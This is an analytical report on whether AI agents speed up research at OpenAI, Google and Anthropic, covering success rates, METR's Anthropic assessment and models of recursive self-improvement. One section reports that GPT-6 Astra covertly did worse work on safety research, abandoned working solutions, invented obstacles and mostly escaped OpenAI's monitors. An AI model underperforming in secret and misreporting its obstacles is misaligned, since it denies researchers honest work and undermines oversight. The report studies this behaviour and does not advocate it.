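Ordinary requests from researchers come without a scoring program, so for the September account, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify how tasks had turned out. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It also left out any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out the unclear sessions can distort the success rate. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear sessions are probably not a random sample, because a researcher who merges code leaves a record, while one who reads a poor answer and closes the window may not.

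In the six months before the September account, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A one-line correction counts the same as an hour of debugging. The November figures cover only tasks that agents completed on their own, so success rates with some human help should be higher. In March, agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. If more than half of all successes that month also needed human help, the total success rate would have been more than 26%.

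In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person half a day to a day. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's definition assumes human direction and doesn't require the system to succeed at most of the longer tasks.

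### Requests change as agents improve

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose each day what to delegate to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in what they delegate may explain part of the rise in success.

If researchers made equal numbers of requests to monitor training runs (79% success) and to write code for the systems that run finished models (25%), the overall success rate would be 52%. If they learned what agents are good at and made monitoring 70% of their requests, the rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the model.

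The bias can also make progress look smaller than it is. Researchers who find that an agent handles the easy jobs may start giving it harder ones of the same length, which would lower its success rate. OpenAI observed in September that its staff were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty. A company could measure the improvement properly by saving its March requests, along with the code and data as they were at the time, and having the October agents attempt them.

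### Which parts of research agents do

To see what its researchers delegate, OpenAI used a taxonomy from the research organisation Epoch AI, modelled on the long-established job classification system O*NET. The taxonomy has six phases, which break down into more than 60 tasks, according to the Ukrainian news article *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. The article says this detail helps to avoid confusing the automation of single operations with the replacement of a researcher. For example, an agent can repair the code for an experiment without having chosen the right scientific question.

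The table lists OpenAI's results next to the phases they fit best. Some of the success rates come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Phase | What it includes | What agents do at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
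| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | High-level planning is a minimal share of their output |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | People still supply nearly all the main ideas |
| Build | Code and datasets | 43% success on research infrastructure, 29% on environments for training and testing models, 25% on code for running finished models |
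| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | 79% success at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | 58% success |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | 69% success |

Agents do worst at some of the programming, even though their time horizons on tests are longest in software. This is probably because test tasks are self-contained, while code for running a finished model has to fit into a large private system and run fast on thousands of chips, as well as pass tests. Monitoring a run requires less invention. The agent reads measurements as they arrive, reports anything that looks wrong, and can usually leave the next decision to a person.

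In January, agents produced mainly code for research and infrastructure. By August they produced more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of runs. OpenAI measured this output in tokens, which understates the importance of planning. A decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment takes thousands of tokens. But researchers also report that people still make most of these decisions.

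The researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, credited people with every central idea. Some of them said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. These are recollections from a small group, and people may remember their own part in a conversation better than the agent's.

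### How much agents work

OpenAI measures agent use partly by what the tokens would cost a customer at list prices. Its own costs are presumably lower. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

| Daily use at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
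| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

On OpenAI's chart, the median rose from close to zero in February to about $150 by June, stayed there into July and then climbed steeply. Willison guesses that the steep climb began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the increase may partly reflect a higher price per token and researchers trying out a new model.

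Agents' running time has also grown quickly. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October, they worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May and equivalent to almost two agents per researcher running day and night. Converting the October figure from calendar days to human workdays, assuming a five-day week, gives about 8 per workday. Running time therefore grew roughly 2.6-fold in two months, if OpenAI otherwise counted in the same way.

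More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, and over a tenth ran at least 16. If a researcher gives each of 16 agents a four-to-eight-hour task and they succeed 35% of the time, about ten will fail. Some failures will look like successes, since OpenAI's staff report that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Agent-hours therefore show how much researchers use agents but are a poor measure of how much useful work the agents produce.

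Changes in the researchers' habits are better evidence that the agents are useful, because they don't depend on anybody's estimate of how much time the agents save. Researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the questions. Attendance also fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These changes fit the agents' 72% success rate on technical questions, although researchers could be getting worse answers from the agents than they would from colleagues.

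### Google's evidence

Google's published assessment is more restrained. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this is the first time Google's safety reporting has included a broad assessment of how far AI automates research inside Google DeepMind.

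Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic when he spoke to the Financial Times. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he attributed the Gemini 4 models' improvement and faster release partly to advances in recursive self-improvement, but gave no details of how it worked. He also credited investments the company had made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change.

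The two accounts are compatible if AI has greatly improved some components but had little effect on the whole. In 2025, for example, Google's agent AlphaEvolve made a key piece of Gemini's architecture run 23% faster. If that piece accounted for a tenth of the computing time, the speedup would cut the total by about 2%. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't show that AI had a large effect on Gemini 4, because he didn't estimate what the models would have been like without it.

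Google has also described successes by agents running on Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google's engineers use the model to debug code and to move large bodies of code to new systems. A team of agents found memory savings that freed more than 300 tebibytes in Google's data centres, roughly the storage of 300 ordinary laptops. Google chose these examples, so they don't show how often such projects fail.

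### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

Ramez Naam also bases his argument against extrapolating METR's chart on OpenAI's and Google's internal data. METR has not measured all the models involved, so he relies on METR time horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, much as Todd did for Claude Mythos Preview.

When Naam compares like models at 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The strongest model available from any company on 1 September has a converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also compares the internal data with AI 2027, a widely read forecast scenario, and finds ratios of 111 and 114.

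OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Two success rates are enough to draw a logistic curve like METR's. If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the results are:

| | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

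The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The table also supports his observation that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. It rose by less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. But the 80% horizons are extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more to tasks of a quarter of an hour, and a curve drawn through only two points fits them perfectly whether or not it is accurate elsewhere.

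The gap looks much larger at 80% success than at 50%, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. That is still a large gap, and it will widen if METR's figure doubles every 3.6 months and OpenAI's every five.

### Is the index to blame?

Naam responds to several criticisms in an addendum, including that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. METR's November measurements give this criticism some support. They put the best public models at up to 27 hours with 50% success, but the conversion had given almost the same length for 80% success two and a half months earlier.

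In METR's earlier data, 50% horizons were 4 to 10 times as long as 80% horizons. If that still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 6.8 hours, which is 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, instead of 133 times. The conversion is based on METR's old tasks, and the new ones seem to be harder for their length, which may explain much of the difference. If the same correction applies to the comparison between similar models, the ratio for OpenAI falls from 33 to between 3 and 8.

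So Naam's largest numbers depend heavily on an extrapolation that METR's later results don't support. This helps his case against extrapolating the chart but weakens his claim that tests and real work differ by a factor of 100 or more.

### Is Anthropic far ahead?

Another possible explanation is that the strongest models come from Anthropic, while the internal data come from OpenAI and Google. When Naam compares OpenAI's data with an estimate for a similar model rather than for the best model overall, the ratio drops from 133 to 33, so differences between models account for about a factor of four.

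Results on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index suggest a lead of similar size. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at about twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to a horizon about four times as long on METR's curve with a slope of 2/3. Part of this lead comes from Fable 5.2 being the newer model.

A fourfold lead is considerable, but it doesn't explain the gap between OpenAI's tests and its own work. Anthropic's agents might also do better at real research than their benchmark results suggest. Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam calls its secrecy irresponsible. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before (Mowshowitz quotes a range of 1.3 to 3 times), but we can infer little from this about how long a task the company's staff can delegate.

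### Impossible tasks and familiar code

Researchers sometimes request things that nobody could deliver, such as an analysis of measurements that a broken experiment never recorded. Even a small share of such requests can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 2/3, its 80% horizon would be one eighth as long as without the impossible requests, while its 50% horizon would fall by only about 40%. If 20% were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, because it could not reach 80% on tasks of any length.

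A classifier that wrongly marks some successes as failures has the same effect. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite when it finds them, so this problem affects its horizons less. Of the three criticisms that Naam addresses, this one probably explains the most at 80% success, though estimating how much would require knowing how often skilled people fail at the same requests. Impossible requests still matter to a manager deciding what to delegate, because an agent that spends three hours on one and returns a plausible answer wastes the manager's time as well as its own running time.

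The two sources may also measure task length differently. METR bases its times on people who are new to a project, and in a test on METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the company's code, a three-hour task at OpenAI could take 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. That difference could account for the whole twelvefold gap at 50% success.

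Naam is therefore right that a laboratory cannot hand 27-hour jobs to an agent just because the agent has a 27-hour horizon, and METR itself warns against reading the horizon that way. The size of the gap is far less certain than it looks from ratios such as 33 or 133. Measuring it would require timing people on a sample of the laboratories' real requests and giving agents the same sample.

### METR's trials with developers

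A randomised trial avoids some of these problems, because chance decides when people use AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed the tools had cut it by 20%.

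The models in that trial are long out of date. They included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was about an hour. METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested that newer models did speed developers up substantially. But METR no longer considered the method reliable, largely because agents had become too useful for developers to give up.

Some developers declined to take part, or kept back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, because random assignment might have forced them to work without it. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. If AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest, it cuts the total from 10 hours to 7.5. But if the developer withholds those five tasks, the trial finds no benefit. METR concludes that the real speed-up was probably larger than its raw data showed.

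Measuring the effect of AI is also harder when developers run several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts four agents on four tasks and all of them finish two hours later. Each task would have taken an hour by hand, so timing the tasks separately makes AI look like a hindrance, even though the developer has done four hours' work in two. To measure this properly, a trial would have to randomise whole days or weeks, and developers would be even less willing to give up agents for that long.

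METR is now exploring other methods, including automatic analysis of coding agents' transcripts. This can cover far more work than a trial, and nobody has to work without AI. But it again requires estimating how long a person would have taken, as OpenAI's figures do.

### Why people's impressions are weak evidence

In the 2025 trial, developers who had just done the work thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. An agent can make a job feel faster because it requires less typing and concentration, even if waiting for the agent and correcting its output make the job take longer. People who finish a task with AI also don't find out how long it would have taken without it.

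OpenAI surveyed 101 members of its research staff about what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the choice was hypothetical, and a team that actually lost 40% of its members might discover that those people had been doing work agents couldn't take over.

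In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Such a one-sided result is unlikely to come from a few people misjudging their own speed. But the survey doesn't measure how much faster research goes, and researchers may prefer the model because it answers at once and is available at night.

Impressions of the same model can also differ widely within a company. Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, a Bloomberg report from before the model's launch, quotes people with direct access who said that Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work, especially on some coding tasks. Google disputed this, and another employee said the company had tested the model rigorously and found no such trouble with messy real-world code.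 The two sides' experience doesn't show which is right, because they didn't test the model on a common set of tasks.

Companies that sell AI models also gain from reports that those models make their own staff more productive. OpenAI has published unflattering numbers alongside the flattering ones, which makes its account more credible, but it chose the measures and outsiders cannot rerun them. Some of the more objective numbers are also ambiguous. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal. Staff say that testing experimental tools now takes one day instead of several, but this speeds up only one stage of a project, and such gains don't show how much the overall pace of progress has changed.

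### When agents hold back effort

These success rates show what agents can do only if the agents try. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

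The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A researcher who gets a refusal can give the work to somebody else, but a plausible failure may lead them to conclude that the idea doesn't work and drop it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so a classifier that reads the same sessions could easily record it as a lack of ability.

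## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Agents do much of the daily work in AI laboratories, but this doesn't necessarily make better models arrive sooner. For AI to speed up its own development, agents must take over longer research tasks, and this must let researchers run more experiments. Those experiments must then produce better models sooner, and the new models must take over still longer tasks. Recursive self-improvement depends on this loop.

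### What the loop needs at each step

To find out whether a model learns faster when it sees its training data in a different order, somebody has to write the code, test the idea on a small model and decide from the results whether to try it on a large one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. An agent that can do a two-day task can make such experiments worth running if its code is right often enough that checking it takes less time than writing it would have, and if the company has spare chips for the extra experiments.

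More experiments lead to better models only if some of the ideas tested are good and gains on small models carry over to large ones. The improved methods then have to go into a full training run, which can occupy many chips for weeks or months no matter how quickly agents write code. Finally, the new model speeds up further AI development only if it is better at research tasks such as debugging training code, not just at mathematics contests.

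An AI company can use an unreleased model to help build its successor while the public is still using the previous model. Brinsa notes that METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models by the day most employees could use them.

The best evidence is the share of research work that agents are taking over. Anthropic grades its AI research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. No area had reached AL5. Anthropic concedes that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to grade AI-generated work is risky. Still, it is hard to explain such a large rise in six months by grading alone.

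### A faster pace or a pace that keeps rising

Agents could make AI research permanently twice as fast without starting a feedback loop. The table shows how many months each of five model generations would take to develop under different assumptions, if the first takes 12.

| Assumption | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace once | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
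| The same, but each generation takes 1.5 times as much research as the last | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The same, but each takes 1.8 times as much research | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |

If each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast and the work gets no harder, the intervals between generations shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations would fit into the first 36 months. That can't happen, so something has to slow the process at some point. One possible cause is that researchers find the easy improvements first, so each generation takes more research than the last. If it takes 1.5 times as much, the extra help from AI only keeps progress steady, and if it takes 1.8 times as much, progress slows even though AI helps more every year.

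A doubled pace is therefore not enough to show that AI is speeding up its own development. Researchers would also have to see the pace keep rising and rule out causes other than AI.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Take a research project that lasts ten months. Six of them go on writing code and analysing results, and four on waiting for training runs and deciding what to try. If agents do the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the six months shrink to 0.6 and the project takes 4.6 months, which is 2.2 times as fast as before. Even if coding and analysis took no time at all, the other four months would remain, so the project could never go more than 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

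1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

Before long, agents speed up a project more by taking over new kinds of work than by doing the same work faster. If agents did 90% of the project ten times as fast, the whole project would go 5.3 times as fast, which is more than twice the maximum speedup possible if they did only 60%. Longer time horizons matter because each increase can move some tasks from the slow part of the project to the fast part.

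The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become faster. In a personal note, Thomas Kwa of METR used this shift to estimate how much coding agents help Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Instant coding would then at most double the number of projects they finish and the amount of code they merge. An eightfold rise is inconsistent with these assumptions, unless much of the extra code is worth little.

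If code can partly replace other work, the gain in research is larger. For example, a researcher might build five versions of an experiment instead of thinking carefully about which to build. In a standard economic model where coding and other work each count for half, eight times as much code gives a gain of the square root of eight, or 2.8. Kwa finds that agents more than double researchers' output in every model he tried, but this relies on the big assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If eight times the code contains only three times as much useful work, the standard model gives a gain of 1.7. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. A reader of Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before while finding good ones about as often.

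### Whether computing power sets the limit

Agents can supply research labour in almost any quantity, but experiments also need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Software progress here means gains from better methods rather than from training a model on more chips. If labour doubles and computing power stays the same, the pace of software progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5.

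The formula treats labour and computing power as fairly good substitutes, and much of the dispute is over whether they are. The table compares the formula with two alternatives, holding research computing power fixed. In the middle column, the inputs replace each other less easily, and the result is the same as Amdahl's law gives when 55% of the work is made faster.

| Increase in research labour | Greenblatt's formula | Harder to substitute | Impossible to substitute |
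|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 12.6 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2.2 | 1 |

The models' predictions are similar for a twofold increase in labour but very different for a hundredfold one. Today's data come from small increases, so they are poor evidence about what would happen if agents could do nearly all the research.

The companies are also buying more chips, but how quickly they can add them depends on factories and construction. Suppose each generation of models doubles research labour and takes 1.7 times as much research as the last, and research computing power doubles every year. In Greenblatt's formula, a generation that takes 12 months is followed by one that takes just over 10. But less new computing power arrives in each shorter interval, so the feedback can speed up development for a while and then level off, in this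 example at just under six months per generation.

### Whether judgement sets the limit

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimated, in an interview for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, that the number of top researchers who drive the biggest innovations in AI is only in the "double digits". If AI systems could match these researchers, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of those systems. Otherwise, adding agents will mostly increase the number of ordinary ideas that get tested. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with nearly all the main ideas, and METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that models designed for them were useful.

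Good judgement and computing power can partly substitute for each other. Suppose one idea in 20 works and each test costs $100,000 of computing time, so a success costs $2 million on average. For a researcher whose ideas work one time in five, a success costs $500,000, and the same chips produce four times as many successes. A company with plenty of chips can make do with worse judgement because it can test more ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some promising directions were found entirely because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

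Experts disagreed widely about where this leads at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Economic models can't settle the disagreement without evidence from inside a laboratory.

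### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff numbers, code volumes, spending on agents and internal surveys. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic held back some information it considered too sensitive.

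Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise them. They reached this conclusion despite having reason to expect no great speed-up. According to the German translation of METR's assessment in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, further improvements get harder to find and much progress depends on ever larger amounts of computing power, so a clear acceleration would take a remarkable increase in something else.

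The published evidence centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted a trend line to the scores of Anthropic's models and allowed its slope to change in October 2025. After that, the line rose 1.9 times as steeply (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic thus made about as much progress in one year as it had in the previous two.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, most of which fit the data about equally well, give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The difficulty scale has no natural unit, so the analyst has to choose how far apart to place the hardest tasks. If they are placed further apart, a model that begins to solve them appears to have improved more.

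The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's published estimate, in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these, which METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models to the analysis. Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors, or its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs.

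Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model, interprets the same scores differently. Like Todd, he suspects that the larger training run behind Claude Mythos Preview caused a one-time jump. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that if one allows for that jump, the pace since then is only about 1.4 times the old one.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
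|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Analysis including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Ord's reading, with a one-time jump | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) |

All of these numbers are above 1, so some speed-up on the benchmarks is likely. The data are much less informative about whether the pace is still rising. A single lasting speed-up would produce a line with one bend, which is hard to distinguish from a gradual curve using a year of results from a handful of models. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

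The index consists of tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. It can also miss progress. Rodriguez notes that METR observed mathematics scores rising hardly any faster than before, although AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's training compute grows every year, but that growth has not accelerated. Ord could still be right, because one large training run can raise scores all at once even if training compute grows steadily over several years.

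If training compute does not explain the speed-up, software progress must have sped up more than total progress did. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in training compute, and that this contribution has not changed. For total progress to double, software progress must have tripled. Under Greenblatt's formula, that takes more than seven times as much research labour if research computing power stays fixed, or about four times as much if computing power doubles.

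Anthropic's staff report gains of that size. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions and little thought, and a person who works faster may still have to wait for a training run. Redwood Research had earlier doubted even a fourfold gain in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It proposed a stricter test: whether the company would give up all AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast with AI could easily be less than four times as productive by that measure.

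METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, so if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI being a cause, since the trend bends at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

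Anthropic's own staff disagree about how much credit AI should get. One large objection, from Tadepalli, is that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and these chips should get part of the credit. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research computing power doubles software progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, so AI gets less than half of the credit.

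Both ways of counting can be right, because they answer different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because agents could use them, none of the increase would have happened without AI. But a government could slow the process by limiting chips for research, the policy that Tadepalli's result supports. His argument is also compatible with Anthropic having sped up. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he checked it against public data, but came away convinced.

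AI does not yet develop itself without people. Anthropic told METR that most of the gain comes from AI assisting people, though staff described early signs of autonomous work in several parts of model training. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. If people still have to make those contributions, they will limit the pace of progress, and speeding up the rest of the work will help less and less.

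METR looked for other bottlenecks and found no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the redactions included its analysis of the bottlenecks. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where the redactions mattered. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

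McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable if AI is speeding up its own development, but the argument also suited Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

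The argument over the index is less decisive than it looks because some of the evidence is redacted. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores are only the part Anthropic let it publish. METR reports that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed among themselves.

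### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to be monitoring all of its internal AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal. Its risk reports are supposed to establish whether it has reached this threshold, and METR has criticised two of them.

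In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It disagreed with Anthropic's argument, which relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating it fully.

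In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

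The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the true value could be 1.3 or 3. The evidence allowed for "less than two", but the phrase suggested a safe margin that Anthropic's own figures didn't support. It is also easy to argue for months about whether such an uncertain quantity has crossed a threshold, while the models continue to improve.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic has therefore not confirmed that AI has already doubled the company's pace. According to Rodriguez, it said only that it was evaluating what the change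 implied.

### Near self-improvement, or paced by people

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR's assessment confirms that recursive self-improvement is close, perhaps less than a year away if the trend simply continues. He points out that the laboratories had been saying much the same and that METR found no clear bottleneck. He was surprised less by the assessment than by other people's surprise at it. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also suggests that Congress obtain the unredacted report.

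This reading depends on the loop continuing to get stronger, and there is little public evidence that it will. METR measured a faster pace over one year. It could not establish that agents will be able to choose research directions or make the central decisions in a training run, and it is unsure whether it missed any bottlenecks. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks could still appear.

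In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They think people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes the world. A drug that agents design in a day, for example, would still need years of trials and a hospital willing to use it. As in Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up would limit the overall gain in speed.

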